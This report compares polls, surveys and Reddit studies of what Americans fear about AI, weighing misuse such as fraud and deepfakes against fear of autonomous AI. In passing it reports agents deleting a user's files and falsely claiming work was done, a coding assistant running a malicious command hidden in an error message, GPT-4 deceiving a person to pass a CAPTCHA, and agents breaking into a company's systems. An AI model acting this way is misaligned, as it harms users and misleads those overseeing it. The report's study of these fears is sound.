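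The longer description of superintelligence, which half the participants read, included the possibility of one person misusing such an AI to control the entire world. On average, people who read the longer descriptions were only 0.14 points more concerned about the 16 items than those who read one-sentence definitions, a difference that could be due to chance. This is some reassurance about the effect of wording, but the experiment tested only whether adding detail changes the answers, not whether a broad item draws more concern than a narrow one.

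People were still concerned about most of the low-ranked items. Every item except the possible suffering of AI systems averaged above 2, or "somewhat concerned". People who worried about one item tended to worry about the others, with an average correlation of 0.48 between pairs. Americans who feared criminals using AI therefore tended to fear AI acting on its own as well.

*Public Perceptions of AI* (2025), by the American polling company Civiqs, provides a similar check on the interviews. Civiqs asked, "In what ways do you think Artificial Intelligence is unsafe?" and weighted the 4,565 answers to represent registered voters. It used AI to help sort the answers, and staff reviewed the results. Each answer went into only one category, based on the concern it expressed most strongly.

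Misinformation and mistakes came first, at 21%, so Claude users aren't the only people who worry about unreliable AI. About half of Americans had never used a chatbot at the time. Malicious use followed at 14%. Deepfakes and impersonation, counted separately, came to 8%, and another 8% mainly feared that AI would become autonomous. Many in this last group mentioned *Terminator* or Skynet, the computer network that turns on humanity in those films. One expected AI to work outside its makers' limits in 10 to 15 years.

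The 12% under "lack of control and regulation" mostly complained that governments weren't regulating AI and that companies were putting profit before safety, so despite the category's name, they don't belong with the people who feared AI acting on its own. Some answers about jobs were also more about people than machines. One respondent wasn't scared of AI, but was very scared of "capitalists who want to replace workers with it".

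The question assumes that AI is unsafe in some way, and Civiqs excluded the few respondents who disagreed or were unsure. Its percentages therefore describe people with a concern, not all voters, and because each answer counted only once, they are lower than they would be under Anthropic's system. The studies are easier to compare by the order of the fears than by their size:

| Worry | Claude users, in interviews | Americans, from a list | US voters, in Civiqs' open answers | Clearer Thinking, rank out of 16 |
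|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job loss or harm to the economy | 22.3% | 64% | 9% | 4th |
| Loss of thinking skills | 16.3% | 56% | 11% | not included |
| Misinformation | 13.6% | 52% | 21%, including AI's mistakes | 1st |
| Criminal or malicious use | 13.0% | 27% to 50% | 14% | 2nd (scams and manipulation) |
| AI beyond human control | 6.7% | 27% | 8% | 13th (superintelligence) |

Malicious use ranked ahead of uncontrolled AI in all four studies. In the two that let people answer in their own words, the ratios were similar, at 13.0% to 6.7% for Anthropic and 14% to 8% for Civiqs. Adding deepfakes to malicious use raises Civiqs' figure to 22%, nearly three times the share who mainly feared uncontrolled AI. The rank of job loss varied much more, from first in Anthropic's study to fifth in Civiqs', perhaps because Civiqs asked what was "unsafe" and many people don't think of unemployment as a safety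 problem.

### Worry for society and worry for oneself

People worry more about AI's effects on society than about its effects on their own lives. In the Clearer Thinking survey, 55% were highly concerned about society and 35% about their own lives. Of the respondents, 43% were more concerned about society than about themselves, 54% were equally concerned about both, and only 2.4% were more concerned about themselves.

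People can worry more about AI's effects on society than about its effects on them without thinking they are safer than everyone else. A retired teacher can't lose her job to AI, but she can reasonably worry about her former pupils losing theirs. Society also includes millions of people who might be harmed, so we would expect people to be more concerned about all of them than about one person.

Some people may nevertheless overestimate their own resistance to AI's effects. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports a May 2026 poll in which 55% of Americans weren't confident that other people would keep their ability to think critically, while 39% of chatbot users said they were becoming overly dependent on chatbots for answers. These questions differ too much for an exact comparison, but the Public Record points the same way. Of the 56% who worried about cognitive dependency,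 only about a fifth expected significant disruption if AI became unavailable tomorrow, compared with about a third of the other 44%. Most of the people who expected significant disruption were therefore not worried about dependency.

A newer survey also found more fear about public life. In spring 2026, Chapman University asked more than 1,200 Americans what they feared, using a list that covered much more than AI. Popular Science's *For the first time, artificial intelligence is a top 10 fear in the U.S.* reports that 51.9% feared AI harming the political process, which ranked third, and 49.7% feared it hurting the economy. According to Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026), AI replacing humans at work and AI harming personal relationships ranked lower, but still in the top 25. The margin of error was 3.79 points, so the exact positions in the top ten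 mean little. The wording of the two AI fears in the top ten also doesn't show who would do the harm. A respondent afraid for the political process might think of a candidate using deepfakes or of chatbots giving voters the wrong polling date.

Clearer Thinking's questions about society and people's own lives covered only AI in general, so it isn't known whether the gap between the two is the same for misuse and for autonomous AI.

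## What people write on Reddit about harm from AI

Reddit is a discussion site with more than 100,000 active forums, called subreddits, each on its own topic. People there often write about AI because a product has just annoyed them. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) collected 5.7 million posts from January 2025 to June 2026 and used a language model to pick out about 575,000 that concerned harm from AI. Frustration with an AI product or service was by far the most common subject, appearing in 45% of these posts. Fraud, deepfakes, AI-assisted hacking, political disinformation and runaway agents together appeared in at most 8%.

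Rowe and colleagues counted harm that people had suffered together with harm they were anxious about, and in more than 70% of the posts the author was the person affected. These percentages therefore don't measure the same thing as a poll. The posts are more useful for learning how people describe harm and whom they blame.

### How a language model sorted the posts

Rowe and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, used Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, an inexpensive Google model, at every step. This means a Google model sorted complaints about Google's products, among others. The whole analysis cost about $3,500 in computing, so others could afford to repeat it.

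To choose which subreddits to study, the researchers wrote an instruction for recognising posts about harm from AI, using a small set of posts they had labelled by hand. They tried it on a sample of posts from across the site in May and June 2026 and kept the 1,000 subreddits with the largest share of posts about harm from AI. They then refined the instruction and applied it to 18 months of posts from those subreddits, leaving out comments and posts shorter than 50 words.

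Two researchers tested this filter by reading 100 posts. They found that 35 of the 50 posts the model had accepted were about harm from AI, as was one of the 50 it had rejected. If the full collection has the same share of irrelevant posts as the accepted sample, about 170,000 of its 575,000 posts don't belong there. Rowe and colleagues tolerated irrelevant posts at this stage because they wanted to miss as few relevant ones as possible and expected later steps to remove the others. But only 21,629 posts ended up under "other", so many irrelevant posts probably remain in the counts, perhaps among the complaints about products.

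The filter may also have missed more posts than it seems. Rowe and colleagues report that it found 97% of the relevant posts, but accepted posts made up half of the test sample and only a tenth of the full collection. If one in 50 of the 5.2 million rejected posts was relevant, the filter missed about 100,000 posts and found closer to 80% of the relevant ones. This estimate is very rough because it depends on a single misjudged post.

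The model then labelled each accepted post in six ways, including who suffered the harm, who was using the AI and how serious the author seemed to think the harm was. On five of the six, the reviewers judged at least 80% of the labels they checked to be correct. For who was using the AI, the figure was only 67%. That label would be the most useful for separating misuse from AI acting on its own, because it should distinguish a fraudster's program from the author's own assistant. The 67% comes from just 12 posts, of which the model got eight right, so its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 85%. The two reviewers disagreed on three of the 12. A better model wouldn't solve the problem that many posts don't make clear who was using the AI.

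Next, the model wrote a two- or three-sentence summary of each post. In a check of 100 summaries, 93 described a harm that was in the post and 96 included the main harm.

To build the categories, the model extracted short phrases from the summaries, such as "API token leaks", and merged those with similar meanings until about 43,000 remained. It then arranged the 20,000 most common phrases into 12 categories and 47 subcategories. Rowe and colleagues told the model how many levels to use and how many subcategories each category could have, but didn't give it an expert list to start from. They acknowledge that they can't tell how human researchers would have divided the same posts.

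Finally, the model assigned each post to every category it fitted. The reviewers checked 129 of these assignments, on 60 posts, and judged 89% correct. Before discussing their differences, they had agreed with each other only 72% of the time.

### Misuse, runaway agents and existential fear

| Subcategory | Posts | Share of 575,000 | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud, scams and impersonation | 16,076 | 2.8% | Cloned voices, phishing, investment scams, identity fraud |
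| Deepfakes | 14,929 | 2.6% | Mostly sexual images made without consent |
| AI-assisted malware and cyberattacks | 2,930 | 0.5% | People using AI to write or run attacks |
| Political disinformation | 2,087 | 0.4% | Fake news and propaganda |
| Prompt injection and jailbreaking | 3,493 | 0.6% | Text that tricks an AI system into ignoring its rules |
| Runaway agents | 8,933 | 1.6% | Agents changing or deleting things without permission |
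| Anxiety and existential distress | 40,959 | 7.1% | Dread about jobs, society or human survival |

The first four rows are the clearest cases of misuse. Since a post can count in several rows, between 16,076 and 36,022 posts concerned at least one of these cases, about two to four times as many as concerned runaway agents. Misuse was also ahead in the polls and surveys.

The count of misuse is probably too low, though. Rowe and colleagues chose subreddits by the share of posts about harm from AI, which favours forums about chatbots over general ones where victims of crime might ask for help. A forum about scams could have thousands of posts about cloned voices and still be excluded because most scams don't involve AI. Posts also had to mention AI, so a post by the father who received the fake call from his daughter wouldn't count if he never realised that a program had copied her voice.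 Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated, so an older victim may not post there.

Runaway agents are a subcategory within a larger category of 50,670 posts about autonomous systems. The larger figure is a poor measure of fear of autonomous AI because nearly half of those posts concern faulty smart devices and robots, such as robotic vacuum cleaners. The posts about runaway agents fit the definition much better. One user returned to find that an agent had deleted their entire home directory. Others described agents that reported success when they had failed, including one user whose assistant repeatedly said a system was "fully set up" when its backend didn't exist. According to Rowe and colleagues, people worry both about what an agent can do and about whether they can tell what it has done and stop it.

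In another case, a coding assistant was trying to fix an installation error when it ran a malicious command that a hacker had hidden in the error message. This gave the hacker access to the user's computer. The hacker intended harm, but the attack worked only because the assistant ran the command without asking the user. Someone who fears this kind of attack could reasonably say they fear criminals, AI agents or both.

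The number of posts about agents and the security of private data rose steeply in early 2026, faster than the collection as a whole. At the time, people were starting to use OpenClaw, an agent that carries out tasks for its user, and a new feature that let Claude operate a computer. The simplest explanation for the rise is that more people had agents that could go wrong. The agents' break-in that July can't have contributed, because the collection ends in June 2026.

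The way Rowe and colleagues chose the subreddits may have exaggerated the rise. They selected forums that were full of posts about harm from AI in May and June 2026, at the end of the period. This method could easily include a subreddit devoted to a new agent but would miss one where people had complained about an older product and then gone quiet. They also don't report comparable trends for fraud, deepfakes or existential distress, so it isn't clear whether worry about agents is catching up with worry about misuse.

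Rowe and colleagues' subcategory for anxiety and existential distress is larger than their four misuse subcategories combined. It includes both a graduate who panics about finding work and someone who can't sleep because she expects AI to kill everyone, without separating them, so it doesn't show how many people fear human extinction.

The researchers also left out most posts about harm that hasn't happened. A hypothetical harm counted only if the post clearly expressed anxiety, dread or other distress. For example, an engineer's calm argument that AI had a one in ten chance of ending humanity would be left out, but a post by a teenager terrified by that argument would be included. This rule affects fear of autonomous AI more than fear of misuse, because scams and sexual deepfakes happen every day, while the most serious harms people expect from autonomous AI are still hypothetical. Posts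 expressing fear of extinction, like the teenager's, are also classified as psychological harm rather than under the danger they describe.

### What users added to the experts' list

Rowe and colleagues compared their categories with the 24 kinds of risk in the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue drawn from expert sources. Their categories fully covered 13 of these, partly covered eight and didn't cover three: environmental harm, the concentration of power, and the welfare and rights of AI systems. They conclude that their method reliably finds well-documented risks. That is true of fraud, disinformation and discrimination, but their categories fully covered only just over half of the repository's risks.

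Several of the gravest dangers only partly match the Reddit categories. The categories include cyberattacks but not weapons development. The closest matches to an AI that pursues its own goals against human values are runaway agents and chatbots that ignore instructions. The second of these subcategories, with 32,427 posts, covers assistants that get the formatting wrong, which is very different from a conflict of values.

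Rowe and colleagues found some posts about the missing subjects, but too few for a separate category, partly because people seldom write on Reddit about harm they can't connect to their own lives. Someone can easily tell that a chatbot has invented a reference, but not that a data centre has made her electricity dirtier. The researchers also made a separate category less likely by excluding most hypothetical harms and discarding the rarer half of the merged phrases before they built the categories. The absence of AI takeover from the list is therefore weak evidence that people don't worry about it. In Civiqs' survey, a minority of voters did mainly fear autonomous AI.

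The categories also include harms that have no close equivalent in the MIT catalogue. Delivery drivers and other gig workers wrote 34,023 posts about algorithms that set their pay or ratings, many of which aren't generative AI at all. Other people objected to companies training AI on their data without meaningful consent, or complained that managers had forced unfinished AI tools on them. One employee said that "the higher-ups live in some kind of dream world" about what AI could do. (Rowe and colleagues paraphrased the posts they published, so the wording isn't exactly the user's.)

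In another 8,477 posts, users expressed grief over chatbots that a company had withdrawn or changed. These posts peaked in August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 and at first withdrew the older GPT-4o, and again in February 2026, when it retired GPT-4o for good. One user said their grief lived "in a little corner of my heart". Experts listing the dangers of AI might overlook this one because it results from a routine product decision rather than a crime or a malfunction.

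Researchers who begin with an expert list of risks can miss harms such as grief over a withdrawn chatbot. *Towards Trustworthy AI* (2025) sorted Reddit discussions of seven chatbots using a risk framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. A fixed list makes products easier to compare, and each chatbot had a different mix of concerns, with privacy associated more with Gemini and security more with Claude. Reliability was the most common concern overall, as it was among the Claude users whom Anthropic interviewed. But researchers using this framework would have to put grief over a withdrawn chatbot under an existing heading or leave it out.

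### Subreddits where people discuss AI's dangers

Which of the two fears is more common can depend on which subreddits researchers choose. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (Zhu, Coifman and Jin, 2026) analysed 2,428 posts from 2023 to 2025 in r/AIDangers, where people mostly discuss threats to society and humanity, and r/ChatbotAddiction, where they discuss compulsive use of chatbots. A language model assigned each post one main theme out of 14. The theme covering misaligned AI, agents and existential risk had 146 posts, while the theme covering misinformation and deepfakes had 43. No theme covered scams or other crime.

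This is expected from a forum called AIDangers, so the counts are little help in judging which fear is more common among Reddit users, let alone the public. They also add up to only 1,185 posts, less than half of the collection, and Zhu and colleagues don't explain what happened to the rest.

Zhu and colleagues used a program to estimate, from each post's wording, how strongly it expressed fear, anger, sadness and other emotions, then averaged the scores within five broad groups of themes. The largest group, with 39% of the posts, was about addiction, recovery and mental health. It had the highest scores for sadness and disgust, but fear was highest in the groups they call "autonomy and sense of control" and "technical risk and psychological recovery".

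Most posts in the first group were about misaligned AI and existential risk. One young user felt "genuinely terrified" after following experts' discussions of AI risk, and feared dying young. Another thought that if a model's instinct was to "catalog my weaknesses", more powerful systems might use people instead of helping them. The group also included posts about privacy, and one user asked whether "embarrassing chats ever disappear".

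The group for technical risk was more mixed. Some users wrote about AI systems overcoming safeguards. In one example, GPT-4 claimed to have a disability to get a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep bots out. But the group also included a customer who couldn't "reach a human" and imagined a future at the "mercy of apathetic AI agents". She feared losing control, but in a much more ordinary way than the users who imagined an AI takeover. In her case, the company that replaced its staff with AI is also easier to blame than the AI.

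A program that scores emotion from text alone may rate "extinction" and "threat" as fearful even when the author is calmly discussing a research paper. Zhu and colleagues also don't report the emotion scores for each subreddit separately, so the difference in fear between the groups could be a difference between two communities, one that discusses disasters and one that helps people stop using chatbots.

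### The company that keeps the data

In the largest subreddit about chatbots, people who worried about their privacy often worried about the company behind the product. Ali, Arunasalam and Farrukh (2025), in *Understanding Users' Security and Privacy Concerns and Attitudes Towards Conversational AI Platforms*, collected about 2.5 million posts and comments from r/ChatGPT, from its start in December 2022 to July 2024. They labelled 1,200 by hand, trained a program on them to recognise discussions of security and privacy, and found 30,240, or 1.2% of the total. They read 440 of these posts to work out a set of themes, then had GPT-4o label the rest. In a check of 100 new posts, 98.5% of the labels were correct.

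Data collection by AI companies was the most common theme, appearing in 43.7% of the posts. 22.5% concerned what companies do with the data, and 9.5% concerned how long they keep it. Security weaknesses appeared in 28.9%, and privacy law and users' control over their data were smaller themes. A post could have more than one theme. Because Ali and colleagues looked only for posts about security and privacy, these figures can't show whether people fear AI companies more than they fear scams or rogue AI.

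Reddit users worried about what AI companies do with their conversations. Some thought ChatGPT was stealing their ideas and registering trademarks on them. Others expected OpenAI to sell their conversations, and one worried that insurers or lenders would buy them and refuse people who had told a chatbot they felt suicidal. Many doubted that deleting a conversation removed it from the company's computers, and one wrote, "If OpenAI was nonprofit, their claim would be more believable."

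In this threat model, the company harms its customers through the conversations it stores. The protections are privacy settings, deletion requests and data protection law, though some users thought that the company had deliberately made the settings hard to use. The product works as the company intends, with no criminal or rogue AI involved, and the company's aim is to make money or improve its model rather than to hurt anyone.

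Fear of misuse can include fear of companies, though companies fit the category only loosely. A lender that uses automated messages to shame people who owe it money is using AI to do harm, and Rowe and colleagues found 8,495 posts about predatory lending and automated debt collection. A chatbot company that trains on its customers' conversations is doing something they may not want, but its reasons have nothing to do with harming them. Without intent to harm, the practice doesn't meet Bengio and colleagues' definition of malicious use. A respondent who fears this would probably still choose "humans" in Quinnipiac's question.

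Some fears about criminals also involve companies. Several users in r/ChatGPT worried that hackers would break into OpenAI and steal their conversations, which would be possible only because the company had kept them. Others feared that a government would demand the records, or that the model would memorise what they typed and repeat it to a stranger.

The later posts collected by Rowe and colleagues suggest these worries didn't fade. Their privacy category has 73,815 posts, at least twice as many as the four misuse subcategories combined. Some are complaints about employers monitoring people or doctors using AI to take notes, rather than about AI companies. But one user was "terrified" that their old chats with an AI therapist would leak or reach the police, even though they had deleted their account.

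Not everyone in r/ChatGPT shared the fear. Ali and colleagues describe some users as cautious, such as those who removed names before pasting in text or ran a model on their own computer. Others asked for information, dismissed the risk or had given up on privacy. One said, "If you don't like it, don't use it." Posts like this can also count as discussions of privacy, so the 43.7% doesn't measure how many people were afraid. Ali and colleagues don't estimate how many users held each attitude. They also think people in r/ChatGPT may know more about AI than the general public, which would make them more likely to worry about technical matters such as training data. But Anthropic's survey of Americans also found distrust of AI companies.

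News about companies and regulators seems to have influenced what people discussed. Ali and colleagues compared the number of posts per day in the seven weeks before and after each of 38 events. Posts about sharing data with other companies rose after Microsoft invested $10 billion in OpenAI, and posts about European privacy law rose when Italy temporarily banned ChatGPT in March 2023. That same month, OpenAI opened its models to outside developers, and a bug let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Because the seven-week windows overlap, the effects of these events are difficult to separate, although posts often mentioned the relevant event.

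Ali and colleagues also checked the users' beliefs against company documents and earlier research. They found no evidence that chatbots read people's GPS location without permission, or that, by the time of the study, ChatGPT withheld features from users who had opted out of training. OpenAI had fixed the bug that exposed conversation titles. But models can indeed memorise and repeat personal data, and ChatGPT still used conversations for training unless users opted out.

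## Which failures people recognise in everyday scenarios

When people imagine something going wrong with a chatbot, they mostly think of a wrong or useless answer. Few think of someone using it to do harm, or of how its developers collected data. These findings come from *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, a survey by Megan Li and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University that gave each of 960 Americans one everyday situation to consider. Most participants liked AI, whereas people who post on Reddit have usually already had trouble with it or started worrying about it.

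### Twenty-four stories about a chatbot called Waso

Li and colleagues wrote 24 scenarios to illustrate 12 failure modes, the recurring ways in which an AI system, its makers or its users go wrong and cause a risk of harm. The 12 came from a list of 14 they had drawn up for *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, their analysis of 499 reported incidents. Many of the scenarios were based on reported incidents, and some on anecdotes people had told the researchers. The scenarios feature a made-up chatbot called Waso, so that opinions of ChatGPT wouldn't affect the answers. In one, Waso suggests a recipe containing nuts for a guest with a nut allergy. In another, a "robot veterinarian" version of Waso responds to a dog's diarrhoea by recommending euthanasia and listing clinics.

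Eight experts checked the scenarios. Each scenario went to four of them, who picked the failure modes that best explained it, then read the researchers' explanation and said whether they agreed. At least three of the four agreed on 21 scenarios. Of the other three, Li and colleagues moved two to a different failure mode and settled one by discussion. The check is fairly weak because the experts had just read the researchers' reasoning and seven of the eight were students. They also chose from the researchers' list, so their agreement doesn't show that the list was complete.

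In August 2025, about half of the participants read only about a use of Waso, and the rest also read what went wrong. Only 18 to 21 people saw each version of each of the 24 scenarios, so a gap of two or three answers between versions is weak evidence of a real difference.

### The fellow writer

In one scenario, participants imagined that they wrote for a newspaper whose editor allowed them to use Waso. Some read only this and had to imagine what could go wrong. The others also read that a fellow writer had used Waso to generate convincing misinformation, including news of a fatal train accident nearby. They rated how likely this "or something similar" was to happen in the real world. Both groups then described a possible consequence.

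In the first group, eight people said that readers would end up with false beliefs, and seven mentioned a loss of trust. In the second group, 12 mentioned false beliefs. Both groups feared much the same consequence, but they may have had different threats in mind. Someone who hasn't read about the dishonest colleague might expect Waso to invent a fact and an honest reporter to print it. That would be a mistake by the AI, whereas the story about the train is misuse. Li and colleagues don't report separately what people thought would go wrong in each scenario, but malicious use rarely came up in the survey as a whole. A researcher who recorded only the consequences would probably have counted many people in the first group as worried about misuse when they were worried about errors.

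### What people foresaw and what they missed

When participants read only about a use, 27.8% of their answers about what could go wrong mentioned poor output, such as text that sounded robotic, and 26.7% mentioned invented facts. They seldom mentioned malicious use or the way developers collect and use data. Yet *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* found that these were the two most common failure modes, with malicious use in 198 of the 499 incidents and problems with data collection in 86.

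For misuse, the comparison is unfair to the participants. Most of the reported incidents harmed people who weren't using the AI system, such as the subjects of deepfakes, but most of the scenarios cast the participant as the user. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this may have discouraged people from thinking of users as a source of harm. Incident databases probably also overrepresent deepfakes, because sensational cases attract reports. The polls leave little doubt that Americans worry about misuse, even if they don't think of it when they imagine using a chatbot for an everyday task such as getting help with a recipe.

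The lack of awareness about data is harder to explain away, since a chatbot's user is one of the people whose data the company may collect. These are the consequences that participants named most often in five of the scenarios:

| Use of Waso | What went wrong | Named by people who read only about the use | Named by people who also read what went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing for a newspaper | A colleague invents news | False beliefs (8), loss of trust (7) | False beliefs (12) |
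| Writing short stories in class | Students write conspiracy theories instead | Loss of creativity or critical thinking (10), trouble at school (4) | False beliefs (7) |
| Planning a long weekend | Waso remarks that the user hasn't travelled for months, which the user hadn't mentioned recently | Wasted time (18) | No notice or control over one's data (7) |
| Finding fun places nearby | Waso gives out a real person's contact details | Wasted time (8), injury (4) | Disclosure of personal data (10) |
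| Proofreading an article about a female chief executive | Waso changes "she" to "he" throughout | Trouble at work (7) | Stereotyping (6) |

Answers were often similar in both formats, so Li and colleagues concluded that the consequences people name depend mainly on what they are using the chatbot for. This fits the newspaper scenario. But in all five scenarios about developers' data, including the last three in the table, the most common answers changed completely once people read what had gone wrong. A user planning a weekend has no reason to think about what the company has stored. Some participants recognised the problem when the scenario described it, so they may lack the habit of thinking about data more than the ability to understand the danger.

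British adults seem to overlook similar risks. In *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, Grosse and Ebert (2025) surveyed 3,270 of them and found that many didn't know how companies used their chatbot data. About a third used chatbots in ways that could expose them to attacks.

Li's participants were unusually keen on AI, which probably affected what they noticed. Of the 960, 93% had used a generative AI tool; 85% had tried ChatGPT, compared with 34% of American adults in a Pew survey. When explaining their opinion of what generative AI can do, 54.8% only praised it, and one called it "non biased and fact based". The 63 people who had never used such a tool mentioned data collection more often, and one said companies had built AI on "the theft of intellectual properties". Some people may avoid AI because they object to how companies get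 their data. If so, a survey with so few non-users will understate public awareness of the problem.

Before seeing any scenario, participants also explained what they thought of AI's impact in general. Job losses came up in 12.8% of their answers, environmental damage in 11.6% and loss of creativity or critical thinking in 10.4%. The scenarios then prompted them to name many other harms that a general question would mostly have missed, including injury, lawsuits, lost income and punishment for using AI where it wasn't allowed.

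### Which failures seemed likely

Most participants thought the failures they read about were likely to happen. Everyone who read about classmates using Waso to write their essays rated this "very likely". Only one person gave that rating to a scenario in which Waso answered a request for a summary with gibberish.

People generally thought that failures in the way someone used AI were more likely than faults in the system itself. This isn't clear evidence that they fear misuse, because failures of use also include students who cheat and lawyers who don't check what a chatbot has written, few of whom intend to harm anyone. Li and colleagues suggest that people may have heard about such cases in the news.

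The failures that people named most often differed from the ones they rated most likely. People drew on their own experience of bad answers when they had to think of a failure, but when they read about a cheating student, they only had to decide whether they believed it.

### Who should deal with the risks

At the end of the study, participants said in their own words who should address the potential harms of generative AI. They named governments and regulators in 48.9% of answers and AI companies in 46.7%, but users in only 11.6% and the general public in 7.1%. Many people named more than one group, and 29.5% wanted a joint effort.

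Some participants thought companies should act because, as one put it, "They built it." But participants often wanted governments to make sure companies did. They also expected users to check what a chatbot tells them, although some said users would first need better information about its limits. Li and colleagues warn against giving people responsibility without the power to act on it.

These answers don't show whom people blame. A participant who wanted strict regulation so that nobody could use AI to "steal, scam, cheat" was asking the government to stop criminals, while another wanted it to make developers use less water. The survey counts both as choosing government, so it can't show whether people who fear misuse want different remedies from people who fear faulty systems.

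The demand for regulation dates back to at least June 2023, when 1,000 Americans took part in an exercise by the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a non-profit organisation. They submitted and ranked endings to a sentence about what they wanted "to make sure" of when making AI safe for the public. *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization*, which CIP published with the results, reports that participants were more concerned about good governance than about any specific risk, though they also worried about misuse. The wording may have contributed, because it is easier to complete such a sentence with a safeguard than with a fear.

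### No failure mode for an AI acting on its own

None of the 12 failure modes covers an AI system acting on its own. Five concern how people use AI: malicious, improper, undisclosed, contested and unanticipated use. Another five concern what the system produces: invented facts, failures of common sense, faulty safety features, responses that don't suit the context and the effects of poor training data. The last two are developers' collection of data and their failure to explain what a system can't do.

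Waso couldn't have acted on its own, because it produces text and images when someone asks and has no access to email, files or money. The robot veterinarian comes closest to acting on its own, but a person still has to take the dog to the clinic. Showing an assistant that cancels its user's insurance policy without permission would have required a different kind of scenario.

The omission follows from how the researchers built their list. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* covers "existing" risks, meaning those that have already caused real-world harm, and leaves existential risks to others. Li and Bickersteth (2025) stated this choice in the title of a conference talk, *From Existential to Existing Risks of Generative AI*. Such a list could still include autonomous AI in future. An agent that wipes a user's files causes real harm, and so did the agents that broke into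 another company's systems in July 2026, but Li and colleagues had finished the list and the survey by then.

Participants could still mention autonomous AI in their own words. The researchers had a code for existential risk when sorting people's general opinions of AI, but they don't report how often they used it. When sorting answers about what could go wrong in a scenario, they put "issues of alignment" in a leftover category with other general failures. The survey can therefore record fears of misuse in some detail, but fears of autonomous AI hardly at all.

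A different list can leave out misuse instead. *Safety Nudges* (2026), a study of warnings shown to people while they use chatbots, asked participants how concerned they were about six risks, including "manipulative AI behavior", privacy and overreliance. None of the six was about other people using AI to do harm, so the results can't show whether chatbot users who worry about manipulation by AI also worry about fraud.

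### A questionnaire with the opposite result

In *Safety Perceptions of Generative AI Conversational Agents* (2025), Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues reported that people thought most chatbot risks were unlikely. In December 2024, they asked 123 Americans to rate, based on their own experience, how likely a chatbot was to produce 13 kinds of output, from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely). The median rating was 1.5 for offensive language, 2.0 for discrimination and 3.0, the middle of the scale, for a group that combined misinformation with unhelpful answers.

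The researchers sorted users into three groups based on their answers, and opinions differed greatly between the groups. The 37 "Hesitant Skeptics" gave misinformation and unhelpful answers a median rating of 3.75, while the 44 "Confident Adopters" gave them 2.0. All of the Confident Adopters gave offensive language the lowest possible rating. Three-quarters of the Confident Adopters used chatbots more than once a week, compared with 41% of the Hesitant Skeptics. Regular use may reassure people, or people who expect problems may avoid chatbots.

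Li and colleagues think their own participants rated risks as more likely because a story makes a danger easier to imagine. That is plausible, but the two surveys also asked about different things. Tolsdorf and colleagues asked about threats, insults and swearing, which popular chatbots seldom produce for ordinary users, and Li and colleagues asked about students who cheat. Li's participants also rated whether something similar would happen anywhere in the real world, which is a much easier condition to meet than a chatbot being likely to produce it. Participants who came up with a failure themselves would also naturally have picked one they considered likely.

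Tolsdorf and colleagues left out malicious uses, environmental harm and economic harm because they considered these too abstract or indirect for a person to observe in a conversation. Their results therefore don't show that people think misuse is unlikely.

### Unlikely in one's own use, but still worrying

People may call a harm unlikely because they take care to avoid it, yet still worry about it. A participant in Li's survey had asked AI for recipes before but wouldn't do so for a guest with a nut allergy, because a mistake could be a matter of "life and death". Participants generally rated physical injury as less likely than other consequences. Someone who never asks a chatbot about allergies can expect no harm from its advice in her own home and still worry about people who do ask.

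A small risk can also become large with repetition. Suppose one answer in 1,000 contains seriously harmful advice and a man gets ten answers a day. If the errors are independent, he has about a 97% chance of receiving at least one harmful answer in a year. He could truthfully tell Tolsdorf and colleagues that such advice is "very unlikely" in any single answer and still worry about relying on the chatbot.

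Their own survey contains a hint of this. Participants also said how much they agreed with several statements, including one that using chatbots could have negative consequences. On average, they leaned slightly towards seeing a personal risk, even though they thought most of the 13 listed outputs were unlikely. They may have been thinking of risks that weren't on the list, such as becoming dependent on a chatbot or losing control of their data.

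Researchers sometimes treat likelihood and worry as the same thing. Tolsdorf and colleagues call misinformation the most prominent "worry" in their results, although they asked only how likely it was. *LLMs for health* (2026) aimed to measure how much people worry about ten risks of chatbots, but asked whether they agreed with statements such as "It is a risk that the AI chatbot ... could leak private information". Someone who has never told a chatbot anything private could strongly agree with that statement without being worried.

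## Voice-cloning scams and sexual deepfakes

Victims of online crime reported losing $893 million in cases connected with AI in 2025, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which covers complaints to the agency's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3). Most of that money was lost to fake investments, and less than 1% to the best-known AI scam, a phone call in the copied voice of a relative. No earlier edition of the report had given losses for AI, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026).

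Fraud and sexual deepfakes are probably the misuses of AI that people can most easily imagine happening to them. Both happen often enough to leave records, so the fear can be compared with the harm. The comparison works better for fraud, because none of the polls described so far gives a separate figure for sexual deepfakes, and financial losses are a poor measure of the damage these deepfakes do.

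### How a cloned-voice call deceives its victim

A criminal needs a recording of a person's voice to fake a call like the one about the daughter's supposed accident. *America's AI Fears Exposed* (2026), a blog post about AI fraud and public opinion, says criminals often take short clips from social media. The caller then demands money before the victim has time to think.

The FBI calls this a distress scam and counts it as confidence fraud, along with romance scams. Its definition also includes the "Grandparent's Scheme", which doesn't need AI. A caller without a copied voice can sob, blame a bad line or pretend to be a lawyer speaking for the grandchild. Cloning makes the lie more convincing because many people treat a familiar voice as proof of identity.

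Criminals also impersonate company executives. Arup, a British engineering firm, lost $25.6 million in 2024 after a deepfake of its chief financial officer authorised a transfer on a video call, according to *America's AI Fears Exposed*. That is nearly as much as the $30 million that businesses told the FBI they lost to all AI-related email fraud in 2025, so one large case can substantially raise a yearly total.

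### How many people worry about AI fraud

The same blog post describes a JL Partners poll of more than 3,000 Americans, taken between December 2025 and February 2026. AI-powered fraud was the most common worry, with 37% putting it among their top three concerns, while 32% chose inaccurate information from chatbots and 28% chose surveillance. The post retells a Daily Mail article and doesn't give the wording of the question, so its percentages are less reliable than figures taken directly from the pollster.

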